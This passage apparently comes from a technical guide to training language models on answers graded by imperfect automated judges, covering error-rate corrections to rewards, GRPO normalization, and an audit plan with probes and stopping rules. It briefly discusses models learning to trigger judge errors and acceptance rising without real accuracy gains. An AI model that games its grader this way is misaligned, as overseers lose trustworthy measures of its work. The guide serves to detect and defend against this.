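Choosing carefully which outputs to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of training without stored answers in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random. In another study, researchers used a Lean proof to check the model's most common answer, and the model scored almost the same as with training on correct labels (35.40 against 35.56).

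### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows the judge's TPR and FPR, a formula can correct each reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J,

where the verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. This is the accuracy correction from the section on small labeled samples, applied to one output at a time. For the judge in the running example, an acceptance is worth (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejection −0.5. Correct outputs then earn 1 on average and wrong outputs 0. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, the rewards would be +5 and −5, which makes each update very noisy.

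GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. therefore apply their corrections after this normalization. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, El Mansouri et al. recover the error-free update exactly, on average. In standard GRPO the result is approximate, because they have to estimate the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

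The correction adds no information about which verdicts are wrong. In the simpler variant, random errors shrink the average update by a factor of J, and the correction scales it back up. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in the learning rate.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. They also report that El Mansouri and colleagues, who measured the error rates on a labeled sample, gained up to 6.7 points on math. One of Cai and colleagues' methods requires only an estimate of how often the checker rejects correct answers, which they get during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small verifier.

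Both corrections assume that the judge treats all correct outputs alike and all wrong outputs alike. When Zhu and Kang used wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates. J is negative on a mislabeled problem, so a correction based on a positive average J still pushes the model toward the mistake. Only rechecking the labels worked. No published work tests either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

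### An audit plan for one filter

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a model in several rounds on math answers that a judge accepts. The model gets 55% of the easy half of the tasks right and 5% of the hard half, or 30% overall. Most tasks have no stored answer, but 2,000 do. The team requires at least 90% of the training answers in each half to be correct.

The team first writes the specification described earlier, including the definitions of easy and hard and the stopping rules. It keeps all 2,000 labeled tasks out of training, using 500 to choose a judge and reserving 1,500 for monitoring.

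Next, it tests each candidate judge with blank replies, stock phrases and correct answers with one number changed. If a judge rejects all 59 examples of one kind, its false positive rate on that kind is probably below 5%.

The running example's judge has a precision of 56%, which fails the requirement. Suppose another judge solves each task before grading the answer, and accepts 85% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones in both the easy and hard halves. Its overall precision is 95%. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts about 234 correct and 5 wrong answers on easy tasks (98% precision), and 21 correct and 10 wrong answers on hard tasks (69%). Only about 31 hard answers pass, so the team has a person check all of them and lets the judge decide alone on the easy tasks.

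After each round, the new model answers the 1,500 reserved tasks. The team records the acceptance rate, accuracy, TPR and FPR for each half, along with answer length and unparseable verdicts. It also reruns the judge on the probes. The team does not use individual failures from the reserved tasks to adjust the judge.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The judge accepts more than 5% of wrong answers on easy tasks | Stop and return to the last model that passed |
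| Acceptance rises for two rounds while accuracy does not | Stop and return to the last model from before the rise |
| The judge's verdicts on the probes change noticeably | Pause and measure the judge again |
| Accuracy stops improving and no other rule applies | Finish and keep the best model |

At the start, the 750 easy monitoring tasks should yield about 338 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts about 7. The 5% limit corresponds to 17 accepted wrong answers, which would rarely happen by chance alone. The limit also leaves a safety margin, because precision on easy tasks would still be about 95% there if the model's accuracy had not fallen.

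If a rule stops the run, the team reads the wrong answers that the judge has newly accepted and looks for what they have in common. After changing the judge, the team needs new monitoring tasks, because the old ones have influenced the design. If a run finishes without an alarm, the team should repeat it with a different random seed. Even two clean runs are weak evidence, because at the failure rate in Zhou's Gemma experiment, two runs in a row would be clean 16% of the time.
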